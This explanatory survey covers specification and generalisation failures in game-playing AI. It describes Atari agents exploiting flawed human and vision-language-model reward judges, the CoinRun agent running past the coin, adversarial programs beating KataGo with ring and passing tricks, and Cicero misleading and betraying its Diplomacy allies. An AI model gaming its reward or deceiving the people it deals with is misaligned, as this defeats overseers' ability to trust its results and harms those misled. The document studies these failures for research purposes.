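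In Montezuma's Revenge, the people judging clips marked down those in which the player died. The game's score has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball on purpose to get an easy hit when play restarted. The judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

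Simple mistakes mattered less. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' answers were wrong, and when the researchers added errors at that rate to the program's answers, performance fell only slightly in most games. It fell a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, perhaps because that game gives so few rewards that each correct answer counts for more.

### AI judges

Since then, researchers have increasingly replaced the human annotator with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. These models don't tire, and they can already recognize many objects and tasks. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) examined their errors in Montezuma's Revenge, a navigation task and Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It focused on false positives, where the model rewards the agent for something it hasn't done. These are likely to be worse than missed rewards, because an agent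 will keep returning to a state that earns undeserved reward. The paper's remedy significantly reduced the share of false positives.

The most encouraging result in a full-scale game comes from Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes an agent, built on Gemini, that plays commercial 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. To teach the agent ASKA, a gathering and building game it had never trained on, the researchers used another copy of Gemini to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. They had adjusted the scoring model's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

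At first, the agent reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same judge supplied both the scores and the reward, so the scores alone are no better evidence than the rising predictions in Hero. In a more convincing test, the researchers trained an agent on tasks Gemini had invented, then told it what to do as it worked through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. This suggests that it had learned real skills from the judge's rewards, though it doesn't rule out inflated scores on some tasks.

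Other AI judges still fail. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to judge whether it had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The curves look like those from the frozen Atari reward models eight years earlier. The vision-language model often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

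Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the errors by improving the judge's instructions before the agent started training. They took between three and ten successful demonstrations and cut each one off at every possible point, which produced many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second model then repeatedly rewrote the instructions, and the software kept a new version only if it raised this score:

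score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The weight is small because false positives do much more damage than false negatives. But this means a judge that always answers "no" scores 1.00, while one that accepts every finished clip and rejects 98% of the unfinished ones scores only 0.99. Once the search found instructions that made the judge always answer "no", it rarely recovered, so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

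Agents consistently learned better from a judge with the improved instructions than from other judges of this type, and the method also worked on a real robot putting a lid on a pot. But the instructions stay fixed once training begins. The clips used to test the instructions come from successful demonstrations, so they include many half-finished attempts but none of the strange behaviour a trained agent might discover.

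The problem is therefore smaller, but it remains. A modern vision-language model starts with far more knowledge than a reward model trained on a few thousand Atari clips, and it is inexpensive enough to judge every game. This makes some exploits less likely, and the ASKA agent is evidence that such a judge can be good enough to learn from. But a judge that never changes is still a frozen reward model, so when an agent finds a behaviour the judge overrates, asking the judge again will usually produce the same mistake. A person who sees the new behaviour can supply information that the reward model lacked.

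*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) looks for the mistakes deliberately, though it deals with language models rather than games. It trains one model to find exploits in a frozen reward model and another to detect them. During the main training, the second model withholds reward from suspicious answers. This should work best on exploits similar to those the first model has found.

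In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell (2025) instead keeps the designer's written reward and adds a correction learned from human preferences. Correcting only a few kinds of move may be enough. In CoastRunners, for instance, the boat could still earn the same points for targets along most of the course, and the correction would only need to cancel the points for circling in the lagoon. The method searches for the moves that need correcting, so it requires fewer human judgements about parts of the game where the written reward already works.

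## The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct, whereas the Atari agents trained on human judgement went wrong because their reward models contained mistakes. CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. Collecting the coin ends the level and earns the only reward. Software generates new levels without limit, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

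Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels until they reliably reached the coin. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable place in each level. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

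This is a Level 3 failure. The agents had excellent scores and did nothing odd in any training level, so the error stayed hidden until somebody changed the game.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often, because the coin tends to lie on its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right, with no input from the screen, collected it in 55.5%. The researchers think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

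Two other checks mostly support the same conclusion. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's score hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

### Two goals with the same return

In training, "go right" and "get the coin" required the same moves. Langosco and colleagues used a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and a discount factor of 0.999. If an agent reaches the coin on its hundredth step, its return is 10 × 0.999⁹⁹, or about 9.06, whichever goal it is pursuing. The two goals earn equal returns in every training level, so more training on those levels would not favour the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version. If two goals have the same best policies throughout training but very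 different ones elsewhere, a method that guarantees only good training performance may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal.

In such cases, Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is simpler for the network or gives more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, the coin takes up only a few pixels, while moving right is almost always useful.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at collecting moved coins, and a larger share helped further. This took only a small but consistent difference in reward. If an agent heading right missed 45% of moved coins and otherwise played perfectly, its average reward, ignoring discounting, would be 10 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.45) = 9.91, which is less than 1% below the 10 earned by an agent that seeks the coin.

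The training coins don't have to cover the whole level either. Shah and colleagues spread them over only the rightmost fifth, and the resulting agent could still collect coins anywhere.

### Too many keys and a bad guide

Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

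With five keys and ten chests, for example, an agent should collect every key, because each one can earn a reward. With ten keys and five chests, it needs only five keys, but the trained agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

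Keys are a real means of earning reward, whereas going right in CoinRun was merely associated with it. The agent had learned to value keys beyond the point where they were useful. Keys also turn up more often than opened chests, so they may have been easier to learn from.

Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that other researchers had built. The agent moves through a 3D world with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

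Shah and colleagues then supplied a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could have noticed the problem, because its observations included the rewards it had just received. But in training, following the partner had never led it to a wrong sphere, so it had no experience of using negative rewards to decide when to stop following.

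When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This loss of skill lowered its score less than being misled did, because an agent that does nothing useful usually scores about 0 or 1, while the misled agent used its skill to collect penalties. The researchers who built the agent suggested training with a wider range of partners.

### Right moves for the wrong reasons

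Older games contain misleading cues too. In Atari Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the paddle are more than 99% correlated. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents had learned to watch the opponent's paddle.

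They noticed this because they had built an agent whose policy was a decision tree, a series of questions that a person can read. The tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both this agent and ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play, even though they could still see the ball.

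The importance map, a common diagnostic tool, had been falsely reassuring. It highlights the parts of the screen that affect an agent's decision. Here it highlighted the ball and both paddles, but it could not show how the agent used them. To fix the readable agent, the researchers removed the opponent from the objects it could observe and retrained it. The agent then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

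The same group altered a set of Atari games by changing values in the console's memory during play. In *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), they tested agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, alongside a few people who had practised only the original games. The table gives average scores.

| Game | Change | Agent, original | Agent, changed | People, original | People, changed |
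|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite | Ice blocks stop moving | 313 | 265 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Agents trained directly on the changed version of Pong scored 18.1, so the change had not made the game too hard to learn. The Kangaroo result is less clear, since agents trained without monkeys and coconuts also scored 0, probably because punching monkeys had been the easiest way to score points.

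In a larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested six standard algorithms on 17 Atari games and 32 altered versions, most of them meant to be no harder than the originals. They also tested four kinds of agent that receive information about objects instead of raw pixels. All the agents had trained only on the original games. On a scale where random play is 0 and an expert human is 1, the standard algorithms' scores fell by 0.5 to 1.4. The agents with readable decision trees had the smallest drop, about 0.2.

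To check that the changes did not simply make the games harder, the researchers recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games tested and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its score in 10 of those games. In Boxing, the PPO agent's average score fell from 99 to −1 when the researchers coloured its boxer red.

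These results show that a high Atari score is poor evidence that an agent will cope with a slightly different game. But they don't measure how often agents fail, since the researchers chose the 15 changes partly because those changes caused most agents trouble. Not every drop is a case of goal misgeneralisation either. The Boxing agent seems to have lost its skill when the colours changed, and the Pong agent may have had the right goal, returning the ball, but a bad way of locating it. All these failures were hidden because researchers usually train and test Atari agents on the same game.

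### Does the agent have a goal?

One objection is that the CoinRun agent's behaviour does not seem to show that its goal was to go right. The network may contain only a collection of reactions, such as jumping near a ledge. Running to the end of a level also fits other goals, such as reaching the tall wall there.

Langosco and colleagues tested the wall explanation by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right each time. They also examined the critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward and guides training. Its predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Even this small network had no single goal that described all of it, because its moves fitted "go right" while the critic's predictions fitted "reach the wall".

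Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give the sceptic more support in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a second program to decide when an expert should take over from a CoinRun agent. When this program was given the screen image, it called the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it was given only the agent's internal features, it called the expert more often with the coin absent, and mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. If so, it would be wrong to say that the agent saw the coin and preferred the wall.

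Shah and colleagues reply that their definition describes only behaviour. They attribute a goal to an agent when it performs some non-trivial task nearly perfectly in the new conditions. This makes the claim testable, because the attributed goal should let us predict what the agent does next.

Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal, p(goal), with how probable it would be if it were following fixed reactions to its immediate surroundings, p(reactions):

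P(goal-directed) = p(goal) / (p(goal) + p(reactions))

In a small grid world, this calculation gave over 99.9% for paths that led efficiently to the wrong place, and about 7% for paths that wandered after the starting point changed. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

Better evidence comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then offered each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and assumed that:

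P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so a short list of preferences summarised the agents' behaviour well, at least in these simple mazes. Training had never required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects.

That justifies using the word "goal" as a description, but it doesn't show that an agent plans ahead or would defend its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "goal" in a stronger sense, for something the network represents internally. It points out that if an agent plans towards the wrong goal, making it better at predicting the world could make the failure worse. The CoinRun results don't show whether the agent had a goal in this sense.

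### Finding the levels that matter

Adding levels with moved coins to the training set works well once somebody has realised that the coin's position matters. It is harder to find such levels without knowing in advance what the agent has learned.

Trinh and colleagues tried having a CoinRun agent ask for help when it was unsure, with the help coming from an agent trained on moved coins. Help raised the score, but with several methods based on the agent's uncertainty, it asked mainly after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random moments worked better than those methods, and about as well as a method based on unusual patterns in the network's internal features.

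Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at Aligned AI, tested proprietary software on the same problem. The software compared pictures from the training levels with unlabelled pictures from 50 test levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person only had to pick one. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.7% of moved coins, up from 59.1%. With no human choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards collected 65.4%.

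Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead search for levels where the agent does badly. Their measure is regret:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in all but one of 10,000 levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.0001 on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. In the unusual level, though, its regret (the reward it misses compared with the best policy) is close to 1. If a second program keeps choosing levels with high regret, the mouse will keep facing levels where the cheese has moved until it learns to look for it.

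Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for an ideal version of this method. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret to within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable, its average return on any mix of the available levels will be within ε of the best. Ordinary training has no such guarantee. If the unusual levels make up at most ε of training, and returns run from 0 to 1, a policy can fail on all of them and still come within ε of the best average return.

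The results depended on how well the software could find unusual levels and estimate regret. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to seek the cheese only when it had been moved in about 10% of levels, while 1% was enough with all the regret-based methods. The strongest method made small edits to difficult levels to create more of them, and used a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three test games even when only one training level in 100,000 was unusual.

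Designers can rarely calculate the best possible return, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had achieved on each level. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in a version of keys and chests. When chests are scarce, an agent seldom gets a high return by chance, so the software underestimates the best possible return and overlooks the levels that matter most. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels and that the software can produce those levels.

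Reading an agent's policy can reveal a problem before anyone searches for failures. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its policy was a decision tree, so the researchers could see that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected. A tree like this is much easier to read than a large neural network.

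Even after someone finds the mistake, further training may not remove it completely. Brown and Young trained some agents to reach one object, then trained them on another. The agents kept favouring the first object's features, even when the second object had none of those features. When the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agents relied on it more heavily and learned less about the second object's other feature. An agent that has learned to run right might therefore keep some of that preference after training on levels where the coin has been moved, which is a reason to vary the coin's position from the start.

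## The superhuman Go program that loses to a simple trick

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. But it has a weakness that the right opponent can expose in an ordinary game of Go, without changing the game as the altered Atari tests did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program that beats KataGo in 97% of games but loses to most amateurs.

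This is a Level 3 failure. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before the team trained a program to look for flaws.

### How a ring of stones gets captured

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

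A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, however well they play. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone in either one would have no liberties, and the usual rules forbid such a move unless it captures something. A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is normally dead. Players often leave dead groups on the board because capturing them would waste moves.

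KataGo misjudges groups that loop round and join up with themselves. The attacker first builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. The attacker then gradually surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. Here is a miniature version just before the end, with KataGo playing X:

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O . X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The ring and the group inside it share one last liberty, the empty point in the middle. X can play there to capture the five O stones and save the ring, but if O plays there first, O captures all 14 stones of the ring.

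Rings in real games are larger, and the deciding mistake comes earlier. In games that KataGo lost despite looking at 10 million positions per move, Wang and colleagues found that its last chance to save the game came, on average, about eight moves before the capture. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before it loses the ring. In one game they analysed in detail, a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

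The loop itself seems to cause the error. The researchers compared positions that differed by only a stone or two, one with a complete loop and the other with a broken one. The change barely affected the real state of the game, but it dramatically changed KataGo's estimate of who was winning.

### Training the attacker

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. Programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

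The attacker has the same basic design as KataGo but a far smaller network. It started with random settings and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that its opponent would play the way it did itself. The researchers began with an early version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever the attacker was winning often enough, they switched to a later version or allowed KataGo more search. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

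An earlier attacker had found a simpler trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo trained with, dead stones count unless a player has captured them. This attacker left stray stones in KataGo's territory, so that territory earned no points. KataGo predicted a win by about 134 points and passed. The attacker then passed too and won by about 86. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. The researchers stopped it by forbidding KataGo to pass early, then trained a new attacker, which discovered the ring.

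More search helped KataGo against the ring attack, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

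The attacker plays Go poorly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, which ranked it at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

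People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help against the strongest program on the same server, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, and also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several more programs.

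### Why self-play left the weakness in place

KataGo's reward was not at fault. As Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Go has a single reward at the end, for winning or losing, and that is what the designers care about. The proxy was the opponent. KataGo learned by self-play, so training improved its results against programs much like itself, whereas its designers presumably wanted it to play well against anyone:

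- proxy objective: the chance of beating a copy or recent version of itself
- intended goal: a high chance of beating any opponent, including the one that suits it least

A program's win rate against copies of itself can differ greatly from its win rate against an attacker when a kind of position rarely arises in self-play. David Wu, who created KataGo, says that rings are normally very rare. Suppose a ring decides one self-play game in 100,000, and each side owns the ring in half of those games. Fixing one copy's blindness to rings would raise its win rate against an unfixed copy from 50% to at most 50.0005%. Against an attacker that builds a ring in every game, the same fix could raise its win rate from 3% to nearly 100%. Self-play therefore provides almost no training signal for handling rings.

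Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some of these versions find the best possible reply to their own play, and a program that could do this would have found the ring attack. KataGo instead searches for improvements near its current way of playing. The attack starts with moves that are bad against a sound opponent and pay off only as part of the full plan, so KataGo, like the bird in Road Runner, would have had to play worse for a while to discover something better.

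Self-play is also known to struggle in games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become less common in games like Go as players improve. The attack is a counterexample, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker.

### Three repairs

In December 2022, after Wang and colleagues published an early version of their results, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. Within months, the original attacker won almost no games. Wang's team then trained the attacker further against the updated program, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

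Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed up on this repair and tried two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows how each defended program did against attackers it had not trained against. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the program.

| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's trick | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost |
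|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | Large ring | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds against improving attackers | 512 | Long ring | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds against improving attackers | 65,536 | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 26% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | Ring around a small group, on a crowded board | 78% | 467% |

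In the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then has to recapture one. But the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier board position, and the attacker has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule and even received an input marking the forbidden moves. Unlike the large-ring attack, the gift attack quickly weakens as KataGo searches more.

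For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo, and the researchers repeated this nine times. The final program lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had practised against. But one newly trained attacker still won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. The defence also made KataGo somewhat worse at ordinary Go. The version it started from beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

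The successful attacks used rings of different sizes and shapes, with different groups inside. People find these differences subtle and can defend against every attack by capturing the inside group first. The defended programs apparently learned about particular kinds of ring but not this general rule.

The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that KataGo might judge whether groups are alive by a local rule that fails on larger ones. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained the new network from scratch by self-play until it could play at the level of top professionals.

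This program had the same weakness. In a position on a small 11-by-11 board where Black was winning, it gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to under 2%, which was about right. The training figure in the table is high partly because the researchers had trained this program only briefly. Adapting the original attacker to it took less computing power than training the program itself.

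Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may discourage a program from exploring. They can't rule out that a much deeper network, or some other design, would solve the problem.

### Results since then

A design that alternates transformer layers with convolutional ones does somewhat better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), it cut an attacking program's success rate from 70% to 24%. The improvement may not hold against new attackers, since KataGo's earlier repairs also worked well against existing attackers but failed against new ones.

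Another idea is to train an agent against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. In an experiment described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, such methods made agents in a two-player game somewhat harder to exploit than an agent that had not trained against opponents. But a newly trained attacker still learned to beat the agents trained with each method more than half the time.

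Professional players now know about the problem. In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he described making messy moves that the program follows until it collapses, and said this works even when the program gets nine extra stones. Ke said people had learned the trick from weak programs built to beat strong ones, so it is probably the ring attack or something close to it. He also claimed it would have beaten AlphaGo, which is plausible because many similar programs share the weakness.

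Beating KataGo by playing well remains very hard. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it by two games to one, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). But Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Pelrine's trick had worked even when his opponent started with nine extra stones.

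### Doesn't every player have blind spots?

Nobody can play Go perfectly, so every player has weaknesses. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because the attacker could practise for as long as necessary against a fixed copy of KataGo, and nobody can do that with a human champion. A champion who couldn't learn between games might lose to some absurd strategy too.

To account for this, Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently do much better. A program can meet this standard and still lose to a stronger player. KataGo fails it even after the repairs, because an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time.

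People also change how they play after a loss. Shin lost the first game of the match badly. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes how Shin switched to a cautious plan for the second, choosing a long, complicated opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won that game. A champion who lost a large ring to a beginner would presumably watch for rings in the next game.

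KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so an opponent who has found a winning trick can keep using it. The developers can retrain the network, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. But retraining takes time, and an attacker can practise a new variation against the repaired program. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, which limited how many attacks the program could be trained on. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks faster, or having the program update itself while an opponent is still learning to exploit it, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target to practise against.

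## The Diplomacy agent that misled its allies

An opponent could fool KataGo only by placing stones. In the board game Diplomacy, players also talk, and winning depends partly on whom they trust. In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, an agent that negotiates with people in English. They tried to make it honest, but whether they succeeded is still disputed. If the false beliefs it gave its allies count as deception, this is a Level 4 failure.

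### The game and the agent

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in 1901. A player who holds 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. Every turn, the players negotiate in private pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. Equal forces block each other, so a player usually needs someone else's support to advance. No agreement is binding, and Meta AI points out on its page about the game that players can misrepresent their plans.

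Self-play alone works badly in Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it can leave an agent with habits that human allies don't share or expect. They therefore also used records of 125,261 online games between people, about a third of which included messages.

Cicero has three main parts:

1. A planner predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's moves. It relies on estimates of how good each position is, learned by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human play.
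2. A language model writes messages to fit the plan, which consists of the moves Cicero intends to make and the moves it would like the other player to make.
3. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

The planner starts again every time Cicero sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, Cicero plays its latest plan.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who learned only after the research ended that one player was an AI. Each player's share of the points in a game depended on the square of the number of supply centres they held. Cicero's average share was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It also won a tournament with 21 participants.

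### Building in honesty

The language model learned from nearly 13 million messages written by people, some of whom were lying. To teach it to match messages to plans, the researchers needed to label each message with the moves it implied. They couldn't simply use the moves each player went on to make, because a liar's moves would differ from what the message implied.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes the solution. For each turn, the researchers estimated how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained a network on the rest to infer a player's intended moves from the conversation, then used it to label the messages with those moves. During a real game, the planner gave the language model the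 moves Cicero intended to make.

Before any filtering, experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board. A filter then screened the messages for remaining contradictions, and in a small test it caught 65% of them.

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it occasionally contradicted its plans. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* went further, reporting that Cicero's creators had intentionally removed its ability to lie. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a more careful description from Mike Lewis, one of those creators, who said Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab", but "sometimes it changes its mind".

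### The price of breaking a promise

Lewis's qualification matters because Cicero's messages had to match its plan only when it sent them. The plan could change seconds later, and Cicero was not required to tell anyone.

The planner did give some weight to earlier conversations. It chose the moves with the highest value of:

expected score + 0.003 × ln(probability that a person would make these moves after the same conversation)

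Suppose Cicero has promised to support England, and that a person in the same conversation would keep the promise 80% of the time and attack England 5% of the time. Attacking then carries a penalty of 0.003 × ln(0.80/0.05), or about 0.008, compared with keeping the promise. The points in a game add up to 1, so Cicero would break its promise for an expected gain of 1% of the points. Brown and colleagues describe this penalty as making Cicero prefer consistency when several moves have similar value, which is a much weaker commitment than keeping its word.

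A human player has another reason to keep promises, since a betrayed ally may refuse to cooperate for the rest of the game. Cicero could not properly account for this, because it did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over a whole game. Its copies did not exchange messages during self-play, since simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. Adam Lerer, another of its creators, said that Cicero wasn't good at judging how much a lie would hurt it in the long term, and that this was one reason the team abandoned deception. The same weakness would also make it bad at deciding when to break a promise.

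### Evidence from the transcripts

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game records Meta had released and found several cases the original paper had not reported. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. It won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

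In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of an area and soon afterwards proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. In another, as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

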